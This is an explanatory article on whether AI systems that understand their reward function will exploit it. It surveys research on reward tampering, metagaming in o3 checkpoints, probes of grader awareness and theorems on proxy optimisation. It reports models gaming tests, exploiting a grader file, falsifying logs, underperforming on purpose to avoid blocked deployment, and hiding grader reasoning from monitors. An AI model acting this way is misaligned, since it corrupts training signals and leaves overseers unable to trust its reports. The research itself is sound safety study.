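# Reward hacking by reflective AI: would a system that knows its own reward function maximise it in unintended ways?

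## The argument and the terms it uses

Reward hacking is behaviour that gets an AI system a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a program asked to fix a bug might write code that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place. AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. A standard argument in the field is that reward hacking will be worse in capable systems that can read their own reward function, because they will look for very different strategies that score higher than the intended behaviour. Researchers mainly dispute one step of this argument, which is that knowing what earns reward leads a system to want reward.

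### How a score trains a system

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a program scores what it did, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For example, the designers of a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, might give it a program with a bug and ask for a fix. When the agent stops, a script runs ten tests and counts the passes.

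The *policy* is the trained system, viewed as a function that assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a the agent might take next in situation s. Here the situation is the files and the command output so far. An *episode* is the series of actions that share one reward, in this case everything from opening the first file to declaring the bug fixed. The *reward function* is the rule or program that turns the episode into a score ("run the ten tests and count the passes"), and the *reward signal* is the resulting number, say 8. *Grader* is a looser word for whatever computes the score in practice. For code, it is usually a set of tests. For conversation, it may be a language model acting as judge or a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict human ratings.

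The score does its work after the agent has acted. Suppose the policy attempts the same bug four times and scores 8, 8, 6 and 10, for an average of 8. A common family of methods, policy gradients, compares each attempt with the average and shifts the policy's parameters θ, for every action in the attempt, in proportion to

(R − R̄) · ∇θ log π(a | s)

where R is the attempt's score, R̄ is the average, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes action a more probable. The two attempts at 8 change nothing. Training makes the actions in the attempt that scored 6 a little less likely, and the actions in the attempt that scored 10 a little more likely.

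The formula does not depend on whether the policy represents the score. The score goes to the training procedure, and the agent may never see it. So if the attempt that scored 10 used a trick, training strengthens the trick even if the agent did not know that a score existed.

### Three things called reward

People use the word "reward" for what the designers want, for the program that scores the agent's behaviour, and for the number that program outputs. In textbook reinforcement learning, there is little need to separate these, because the theory rests on the assumption that a designer can attach rewards to situations so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) question that assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the intended reward function, which would encourage the intended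 task, from the implemented one, which is typically a computer program running on a nearby machine, and they distinguish both from the observed reward that reaches the agent.

The coding agent example shows how the three differ. Suppose two of the ten tests mistakenly reject correct code, and the original, buggy program passes five. The agent could fix the bug. It could instead special-case the tests by writing code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers. Or it could edit the scoring file to report ten whatever the code does.

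| What the agent does | Is the bug gone? (what the designers want) | Passes under the original scoring rule | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Special-cases the tests | No | 10 | 10 |
| Edits the scoring file | No | 5 | 10 |

Special-casing exploits a gap between the first column and the second, because the rule, working exactly as written, scores the wrong program higher. Editing the file creates a gap between the second column and the third. The original rule still scores the code at five, but training no longer uses that score.

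### Reward hacking and its kinds

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper defines it as occurring when an easy trick can satisfy the letter of the written objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which could shut its eyes if rewarded for seeing no mess, or make messes to clean if rewarded for cleaning them up. Another example is an agent that discovers a buffer overflow (a programming error that lets data spill into memory it should not reach) in its own reward function and uses it to get an extremely high score. For such an agent, the overflow would be part of how its environment works rather than a bug, and exploiting it would be as valid a strategy as any other.

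This definition does not refer to what the system knows or wants. Amodei and colleagues give an example from genetic algorithms, which produce designs by random variation and selection. A circuit meant to keep time evolved into a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer. Selection was enough to exploit a gap in the objective, even though the circuit had no beliefs about its score.

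Researchers have since split the definition in two. The first part is *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests. The second is optimising the reward for its own sake. For example, a system might overwrite its reward function to return the largest value the machine can store, or search for the odd input that its particular reward model rates highest. Evidence for the first is weak evidence for the second, because many motives could lead a model to hard-code test answers.

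*Reward tampering* means changing the reward function, its inputs or its output. The older name is wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever to stimulate the reward area of their own brains. The rats pressed it instead of eating or sleeping. Amodei and colleagues treat tampering as a form of reward hacking. They argue that it is possible because something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute even the most abstract score, and an agent with a wide enough range of action could reach it. They suspect that this form is particularly difficult to avoid. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming and divide it by target. An agent may interfere with the scoring program (or the feedback that trains it) or with the information that reaches the program. By that standard, the robot that makes messes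 in order to clean them is gaming its reward function, while the robot that shuts its eyes is tampering with the function's input.

Tampering is a kind of act, whereas "optimising the reward for its own sake" describes a motive, so either can occur without the other. An agent might edit a scoring file only to get past a check that blocks its next step. Another agent might care only about its score and never touch the file, because gaming the tests was easier.

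*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes an early case of tampering without a motive. It occurred in Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat built in the late 1970s to discover useful rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to a good result. One rule arose that only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which raised its own rating. This "parasite" corrupted the credit records behind the ratings, although it was just a few lines of code with no concept of a rating. Lenat fixed the problem by putting the scoring code where Eurisko could not modify it.

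*Reward-seeking* is the motive of choosing actions because of what one believes the grader rewards. It is terminal if the system seeks reward for its own sake, and instrumental if reward is a means to some other goal. "Wanting" and "believing" are shorthand here for patterns in what a system does and computes, and don't imply that it has experiences. A system wants reward to the extent that it would choose a high score on an unfinished task over finishing the task without that score.

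### The argument in five premises

A *reflective system* is one that can reason about its own reward, training and goals.

1. Mismatch: the reward function scores some unwanted outcomes higher than the intended ones.
2. Knowledge: the system knows, or can find out, what the function rewards.
3. Motivation: the system chooses actions because the grader rewards them.
4. Search: the system can find and carry out the higher-scoring unwanted strategies.
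5. No brake: nothing else in the system's motives, training or circumstances outweighs the gain.

Therefore the system will deliberately pursue unwanted strategies that score higher, including strategies that training has never rewarded before.

That last clause distinguishes the argument from ordinary reward hacking. The time-keeping circuit came from a selection process that could favour only what it had already tried. A reflective system could work out in advance what a strategy would score, and so adopt one that had never been reinforced. Designers who watch for bad habits developing during training might then see none.

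If all five premises hold without qualification, the conclusion is hard to dispute, but most of them can be partly true. A system may know roughly what its grader rewards but be wrong about the details. It may treat reward as one consideration among several, and the gain from a hack may be too small to matter. Weaker premises support only a weaker conclusion, for example that the system will sometimes take a shortcut when the shortcut is obvious and nobody is likely to check.

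The standard argument relies heavily on greater capability, which supports some of its premises more than others. It clearly supports premises 2 and 4, since a more capable system is better at working out how its grader behaves and at carrying out complicated plans. It may also support premise 1 a little, as Amodei and colleagues argue that a viable hack is more likely to exist when the agent is more complex and has more strategies available. Greater capability does not directly support premise 3. It could strengthen or weaken premise 5, because a more capable system is also better at recognising what its designers meant and at predicting whether they will catch it.

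The *reward maximiser*, at the far end, is an idealised agent that always picks the plan with the highest expected reward. Premise 3 is true of this agent by definition, and it is restrained only by things that lower expected reward, such as a risk of detection followed by a penalty. Most of the formal work on tampering concerns agents of roughly this kind. Everitt and colleagues, for example, count any agent that optimises a reward signal as a reinforcement-learning agent. That definition is reasonable for proofs, but it does not automatically cover a language model trained with reinforcement learning. In the policy-gradient example above, the training procedure pushes the score upwards, but this does not establish what the resulting policy aims at, if anything.

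### Early versions, and the gap between knowing and wanting

In a March 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro asked the audience to picture a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts its wins (transcript in Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). The robot acts on a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. If the function amounts to "make this register as big as possible", the robot can run a small sub-program that increments the register instead of playing chess. This problem does not arise if the function refers to what the designers want to happen in the world. In the paper behind the talk, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008), he concluded more generally that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their means of measuring utility from corruption.

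So the same robot, with the same knowledge and the same access to the register, wireheads under one goal and resists wireheading under the other. Premise 2 therefore does not entail premise 3, and the inference from "it can read its reward function" to "it will maximise its reward function" needs another premise.

Some writers at the time did not distinguish the two. Yampolskiy reports a belief that any system intelligent enough to understand and change itself would stop doing anything useful, since it could produce its reward directly. He also reports what he calls a newer consensus, that an agent able to predict the consequences of modifying itself would choose not to wirehead. He is unpersuaded and considers the problem unsolved, partly because no real agent predicts such consequences perfectly.

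Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a more general version called "perverse instantiation", in which an AI does what people ask in an unforeseen and destructive way because that is the easiest way to satisfy the request. A reading-group post on the chapter, *Superintelligence 12*, gives the example of an AI that is told to make people smile and does so by manipulating their facial muscles. Wireheading is the special case in which the AI's goal is to maximise a reward signal and it manipulates the signal. Bostrom also considers an AI that learns to please its trainer for reward, and expects this to fail once the AI is powerful enough to get more reward by seizing the reward mechanism.

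To the objection that such a clever AI would know what people meant, Bostrom replies, as the post summarises it, that the AI does know, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what its programmers meant. This is a good reply, but the same reasoning applies to reward: knowing what the grader rewards does not make a system want it either. The smile example assumes that the AI already has its goal, but for a trained system, someone has to show how it acquired that goal.

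Bostrom (2012) had earlier defended the underlying principle, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds, with some caveats, that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. It concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones a given training method tends to produce. Reinforcement learning might well produce systems that want reward. People who accept the five-premise argument usually think it will, while others argue that it generally will not. Both claims are about training, and a system's insight, however great, does not establish either of them.

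People can also know how they are rewarded without exploiting it. Two students can know equally well how an examiner gives marks, yet one works at the subject while the other copies assignments or breaks into the school's computer to change the grade. Yampolskiy lists both forms of cheating among the human analogues of wireheading.

### Which premises the coding agent's shortcuts need

Special-casing the ten tests requires premise 1, and the mismatch here is in what the tests measure. Two of them reject correct code, and all ten use fixed inputs that can be matched with a lookup table. What else special-casing requires depends on how the behaviour came about.

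An agent that passes tests by writing a lookup table may be acting from habit. During training, an attempt happened to special-case a test and scored above average, and the update made the trick more likely. This history doesn't require premises 2 and 3. It requires only weak forms of premise 4, since the policy must be able to stumble on the trick, and premise 5, since nothing in training punished it. Alternatively, the agent may reason its way to the trick. It reads the test file and sees that an honest fix will fail two tests (premise 2), cares about the number of tests passed because that is what the grader rewards (premise 3), writes the lookup table (premise 4), and finds no sufficient reason to hold back, such as an instruction to fix the underlying bug or a reviewer who will read the code (premise 5). A third possibility is that the agent took "make the tests pass" to be the job.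 It then knows about the tests but is pursuing the task as it understood it, so premise 3 is false. All three histories can lead to the same lookup table, so the cause cannot be identified from the code alone.

Editing the scoring file relies on a different mismatch. The original rule does not favour the buggy program, but the system as a whole passes along whatever score the file reports. Correcting the two bad tests would raise the honest fix's score to ten, so neither shortcut would beat it, though an agent that could not find the fix would still gain from either one. Running the tests on fresh inputs would defeat the lookup table, but an edited file would still report ten. Putting the scorer on a machine that the agent cannot reach would prevent the edit, but the agent could still use a lookup table.

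Editing the scoring file also requires stronger versions of premises 2 and 3. Under premise 2, the agent must know which file computes the score, where it is, and that somebody reads the result from it; knowing what the tests check is not enough. Under premise 3, the agent must care about the reported number, as an end or as a means to something else. Altering the file does not help an agent that wants a working program or one that wants the code to pass the tests, because the code still fails five of them. A policy could conceivably pick up the habit by accident, as Eurisko's parasite rule did, but an accidental edit that leaves the script running and reporting a score of ten is presumably much rarer than an accidental shortcut in ordinary code.

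With write access, premise 4 is very easy to satisfy, since the change may be a single line. Premise 5 is harder to satisfy than it is for special-casing, because a rewritten scorer is conspicuous to anyone who looks and hard to pass off as a clumsy attempt at the task. Even a mild aversion to cheating or a modest chance of inspection could be enough to stop the system from rewriting it. For a pure reward maximiser that expects no inspection, special-casing and rewriting the scorer tie at a reward of ten, unless the scoring file can also return eleven.

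## How a system can know what it is rewarded for

An agent must learn about its scoring file before it can deliberately rewrite it. Ordinary language-model training does not provide this knowledge directly.

### Why a model cannot simply look up its reward

During reinforcement learning, a language model responds to text made up of the task, what it has written so far and the output of any tools it has used. The score R comes afterwards and goes to the training procedure, so it is not part of s, the situation that the policy responds to. The next episode's prompt does not reveal the previous score either.

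Some other agents do receive their reward. In the formal models that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent receives an observed reward, and Omohundro's chess robot had a register it could inspect. Designers could similarly show a language model its score after each attempt. A coding agent may also run the tests itself and see that eight of ten pass, but it still has to infer from that result that the grader will run the same tests and count them in the same way.

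A model that "reads its reward function" is usually inferring what the grader rewards. Introspection would not help much, because the network contains parameters that past scores have shaped, not a copy of the scoring program. These parameters can make a model very good at satisfying a grader that it could not describe, just as a student may learn to write essays that a teacher likes without working out what the teacher is looking for.

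Training can still teach a model to think about its grader. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of working text, before they answer, and training changes the probability of that passage as well as the answer. In an invented example, a model tries some coding tasks many times, and in 2% of its attempts it guesses what the hidden tests check. Of those attempts, 60% pass, compared with 50% of the others, so the average pass rate is 50.2%. Attempts with a guess beat the average by 9.8 percentage points and the rest fall short by 0.2, so training makes guessing more common. This can happen even if the guesses are wrong, as long as attempts that include them score better, perhaps because thinking about tests reminds the model to handle an empty list.

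### Five routes to the knowledge

A model can learn about its grader from the scoring code, the prompt, or documents it trained on, or it can guess from clues in the task. It can represent this information in its internal activity without writing any of it down.

A system can learn most exactly what it is rewarded for by reading the scoring code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that found a file called grader.py in its sandbox, the closed-off workspace where it was running. The file checked for a particular way of parsing text, and the model inserted that pattern into a program that had no use for it. This transcript was chosen as an illustration, but the paper also measures how often o3 checkpoints open or search for a grading script. On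 tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the rate reached a third of samples. An agent that cannot find the file may still be able to probe it from outside, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did when it built submissions that would reveal a hidden test suite.

A description of the reward in the prompt is easier to find, but a model may not believe it. In another of their transcripts, the user asked for an odd number, while metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewards even ones. The o3 checkpoint followed the grader's preference instead of the user's request. Other models distrusted such descriptions. One took a stated grader preference to be a trap. Another sided with the users because it guessed that the real graders would reward that, despite the description in the prompt.

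Training documents can give a model general knowledge about grading before it encounters a grader. Language models learn from text that includes research papers and blog posts about how companies train them, so a model may know that hidden tests commonly score coding tasks. Developers can also plant such knowledge. Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented documents about what graders prefer. In their early trials, models could state the planted fact when asked but often failed to use it in a task. A model can therefore satisfy premise 2 when questioned without satisfying it during a task.

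Often the model has no file or description of how it is scored, so it has to guess. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) quotes an o3 checkpoint deciding whether to falsify a log. The checkpoint speculates that a language model might rate how believable its answer is, or that the scoring might depend on certain keywords. The prompt had described a job that involved keeping a log, and the checkpoint came up with the scoring method itself.

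As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and patterns in them can correspond to ideas such as "someone will grade this". These patterns, called internal representations, hold knowledge more than they supply it, because the network must have built them from its training and the text in front of it. They matter to premise 2 because a model could know about its grader, and use that knowledge, without ever mentioning grading in its chain of thought.

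### How often o3 reasoned about its grader

In a March 2026 study, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI measured how often models reason about graders and monitors that the task does not mention. They call this *metagaming*, after the tabletop-game term for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. In a scenario that threatens a worker with penalties for a bad reading, a model is metagaming if it wonders how the evaluators will score the transcript, but not if it thinks only about the penalties.

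The study used checkpoints from a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and came before any safety or alignment training. An automated monitor checked each chain of thought for metagaming, and the main measure is the share of samples it flagged. The samples came from alignment evaluations, which are staged situations in which a model might lie, cheat or underperform on purpose, and from hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally to measure capability.

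The study also tracked a narrower category, alignment-evaluation awareness, in which the model remarks that the scenario looks like a test of its alignment. Such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment evaluations over the training run, although the run contained no alignment environments. They stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model had not just picked up a phrase that it used everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of evaluation. It also increased during later OpenAI training runs, though Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined only o3 in depth.

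In the log-falsification scenario, the flagged share climbed steadily while the amount of reasoning per sample stayed about the same. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention any given topic, but it cannot explain the increase there.

Another comparison better shows what prompts the reasoning. Two versions of a question-and-answer test both told the model that it was being evaluated. In the first, a score above a threshold would block its deployment; in the second, a score below the threshold would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where doing well had an unwelcome consequence. Because the model was told about the evaluation in both versions, access to that information does not explain the difference.

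A footnote in the version OpenAI published supports this reading. It reports that when researchers later asked the model to tell real transcripts from evaluation transcripts, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same stretch of training. Training seems to have made o3 more inclined to raise the subject without making it much better at recognising tests. Premise 2 requires only that a system can find out what its grader rewards. The full argument also requires the system to use that knowledge when choosing what to do, and o3 moved towards doing so.

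As training went on, the checkpoints searched their environments for a grader more often and reasoned about "reward" more explicitly. One wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". But more thinking about oversight did not always lead to worse conduct. In one scenario, the model answers a private survey about possible upgrades and then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The rate of misaligned actions, such as falsifying the copy, was high throughout and showed no significant net change.

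This kind of reasoning is difficult to count, partly because o3 developed its own vocabulary for it. It came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the scenario, which the researchers noticed only after a lot of manual reading. A monitor that searched for the word "grader" would have missed some of this reasoning. The researchers also chose the five scenarios they examined most closely because they were easy to integrate, so an average across them has no special meaning.

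### What remained in the released model

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, and its effect on metagaming varied greatly by scenario. When the task was a programming problem with no solution, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% of samples at the late checkpoint to 58.3% in the released model. In the log-falsification scenario, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, while deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

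The large fall may not be a success, even though misaligned actions in that scenario dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for honest reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader while still being guided by them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which happened. The programming result suggests that alignment training doesn't reliably remove the habit of thinking about the grader. A model that already guesses what its grader will reward can often pass alignment training by adjusting the guess, which may be a smaller change than coming to care about the user.

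Explicit metagaming is rare in everyday use. OpenAI sampled recent internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations. In ChatGPT, it confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns. The two rates cannot be compared because they cover different models and units, but both are far lower than the rates in the staged scenarios. Most ordinary requests give the model no incentive to cheat and little reason to think it is being tested.

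### Grader awareness that stays unspoken

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has looked for grader awareness in activations as well as in words. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, which takes the activations h at some point in the network and computes a score

w · h + b

where w is a direction that researchers fit using examples in which the idea is present or absent, and b is a constant. A high score means that the activations resemble those that accompany the idea. To test whether the network uses the idea, researchers can *steer* the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of some direction v while it runs, so that h becomes h − αv, and then watch what the model does.

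Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released with the model, describes the model's tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded. The company judged the effects on behaviour to be modest but considered the trend worth watching. Højmark and colleagues recount that early snapshots of the model speculated in writing about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. They also recount that a monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

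Opus 4.8's 5% and o3's 20.6% are not directly comparable, because the o3 figure counts written remarks about alignment tests in evaluations, while the Opus figure counts patterns in activations during training. A probe can also fire on something related, such as ordinary care about correctness, so the exact share depends on how well the probe isolates grading and on where researchers set the threshold. The finding still shows that reading the chain of thought can miss some of what a model represents about its grader.

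The evidence is stronger for a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two configurations of one network, with extra safeguards on Fable. According to Højmark and colleagues, probes showed that the network represents easy-to-hack environments differently from hard-to-hack ones, and that both this difference and unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. Steering against the grader representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Anthropic reports that this change was in how the model communicates in coding environments, and that grader awareness is lower in deployment than in training.

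The steering result matters because a probe can only show that a network represents information about grading, and a network may represent many things that never affect its behaviour. If removing the representation lowers the model's reward, the model was probably using it to earn reward. But steering can also lower the score by disrupting the network, so the most important comparison is with equally strong steering in an unrelated direction. A model can also use a representation of the grader without aiming for a high score. If it uses the likely checks as evidence of what good work looks like, removing the representation would lower its score too.

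### Does such reasoning reveal a bad motive?

Critics of the metagaming research argue that it is harmless for a model to reason about where its input comes from. Predicting text well involves working out who wrote it and why, and a capable reader does the same with any ambiguous request. If a prompt asks for a function that sorts names, considering whether hidden tests include accented letters is one way of working out what the person wants. The critics add that the boundary between "inside" and "outside" the scenario exists only in the mind of the prompt's author. To determine whether it is supposed to think about grading, a model has to think about the author's purpose, which may already count as metagaming.

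In one transcript from the study, researchers gave an o3 checkpoint a piece of text and asked whether the text was part of a process by which developers oversee the checkpoint's behaviour. The checkpoint reasoned at length and answered incorrectly. Any model would probably have had to reason about oversight to answer that question.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept much of this. They write that metagaming is harmless in itself and describe it as broadly useful reasoning. They looked for signs of a malicious character in o3's reasoning and found none, and successful reward hacking remained very low across the training environments. But they worry that a model that behaves well because it expects to be monitored may behave badly when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody is watching. Its good results in evaluations would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

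The objection is also weaker for some of the examples than for others. In one, the instructions tell the model not to use code for intermediate calculations. The model considers using code anyway, realises that observers would see it run, and decides that it had better comply. It already knew what the user wanted, so it was reasoning about whether it would be caught rather than trying to clarify the request. Guesses about hidden tests often serve both purposes, and a single count of metagaming doesn't separate them from cases like this one.

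The critics' account can't explain the trend on its own. If o3 thought about oversight only because capable readers always consider the source of a text, the rate at which it did so should have followed its ability to recognise tests, but that ability stayed roughly flat while the rate rose tenfold. Training evidently encouraged the habit. However, reinforcement would encourage it in any model that happened to score better when it thought about the grader, as in the invented example of the hidden tests. The increase therefore doesn't show whether o3 wanted a high score or had merely learned a useful way of working.

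### Models are often wrong about the grader

A model can metagame from mistaken beliefs, and frequently does. It may recognise that it is in an alignment evaluation but conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction, when the intended behaviour is to refuse a dangerous one. Over its training, o3 considered an increasingly wide range of hypotheses about what was rewarded, which does not suggest that it was converging on the correct one. It used "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably. In the five scenarios, it also wrote "Redwood" (after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation) more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a loose label for anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment.

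The five-premise argument requires the agent to have fairly accurate beliefs about its particular grader. Knowing only that tests score this sort of task is not enough to build a lookup table or find the right scoring file. An agent with a false belief about its grader may still do something unwanted, such as padding a program with unrequested checks, but it will not reliably get a higher score for it.

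Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to reduce such errors, since a wrong guess tends to score badly. But in deployment there may be no grader, and a model that tailors its work to an imaginary one will get no signal that it has guessed wrong.

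## Why the highest-scoring strategy can be far from the intended one

An agent that understands its grader perfectly and can't interfere with it may still do something its designers didn't want. This depends on premises 1 (mismatch) and 4 (search). Researchers call the implemented reward function the *proxy* and the intended one the *true reward*.

### Unforeseen maxima

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, named two forms of the problem in articles on the website Arbital. An *unforeseen maximum* occurs when designers choose an objective with one way of satisfying it in mind, but a different way scores higher. At a 2009 conference, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving an AI the goal of getting better at compressing its observations, which he expected to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could do better by building devices that encrypt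 very regular data and later reveal the key. The data would look random and resist compression until the key arrived, then compress to almost nothing, a bigger gain than a discovery in physics would bring.

Yudkowsky uses the term *edge instantiation* for the tendency of the highest-scoring option to be an extreme one. An objective usually includes only a few of the things people care about, so the highest-scoring plan produces as much as possible of those few things and takes the resources from everything else. Yudkowsky expected patches to help little, because once designers forbid one extreme plan, the next-highest-scoring plan is often extreme too.

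New options never lower the highest score an agent can reach, but they can completely change the plan that reaches it. The coding agent scores highest with the honest fix, which passes eight tests, until it can read the test file and use the lookup table, which passes ten. The highest-scoring plan switches directly from one to the other, without intermediate plans that move gradually further from the intended one and would warn the designers.

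Weak search can also hide a hack. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a model's attempts at a task is a hack, and that hacks always score highest. If the designers draw ten attempts and keep the best, they get a hack 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 attempts they get one about 10% of the time, and with 100,000 a hack is almost certain. Designers who tested with ten attempts would probably have seen nothing wrong, even though the model and the grader are the same in each case.

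Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a real jump of this kind in Half-Cheetah, a widely used simulation in which a two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. Better optimisation produced a cartwheeling robot that outscored earlier ones by so much that it broke the simulator.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of edge instantiation. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, the attributes compete for limited resources, and the proxy rewards only some of them. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of these four, and the resource limit caps the sum of their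 squares at 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If diversity and well-being cannot drop below zero, the proxy is highest when they are at zero and the other two are at about 7.1, for a total of 14.1.

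Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. The damage therefore depends on how low that minimum is. In the example it is zero, and the system finishes only slightly worse off than it began. Their main theorem is that if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true reward below any given level.

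The theorem requires that states far enough away in any direction be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with true reward of at least u is closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns are the usual reason to expect this. The theorem also assumes that the optimiser raises the proxy as high as possible and that nobody revises the proxy along the way.

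Relaxing these assumptions gives two remedies. The first is to make the system hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that every gain in the proxy is a true gain. But this can rule out improvement. In the example, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so a system that has to leave them at 7 cannot improve anything. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it always covers what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state, which in the example is the total of 20.

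### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues ask what a proxy would have to be like for optimising it never to do harm. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected total reward. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

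"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, meaning that no strategy scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. This holds as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

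That safety disappears if the robot can clean a room on some days and skip it on others. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day averages 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward. So the proxy ranks the first policy higher, although the second earns nearly three times as much true reward.

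In general, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two non-constant linear functions never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders within some region, however small, they must rank all policies the same way. Considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum therefore does not help. If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, however, there are always unhackable proxies that avoid both constant values and a ranking identical to the true reward's.

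This makes a weak form of premise 1 almost unavoidable, but one trivial disagreement between the proxy and the true reward is enough to make the proxy hackable. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but happen to be excellent, even though, as Skalse and colleagues point out, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call their definition arguably too strict and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

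*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a reasonable proxy, meaning one that correlates with the true reward in the situations a trusted *reference policy* encounters. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), *Correlated Proxies* defines such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The recommendation system would qualify, with its starting state as the reference, because its true reward falls from 16 to 14.1.

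### How true reward rises and falls

These theorems do not predict how far a given proxy can be optimised before the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against each of these proxies and tracked the true reward.

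One of their methods was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They measured how far this moves the policy by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

summed over all possible answers y. If the starting policy gives some answer 1% of the time and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n, the conventional formula is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed the curve

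R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the errors of the proxy catch up. The peak is at d = α/2β and the gain is gone at d = α/β. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.1.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed (n) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 2.5 |
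| 10 | 100 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The peak in the table is far outside that range, and they observed declines at much smaller d. With reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d). That method required much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so distances are not comparable across methods.

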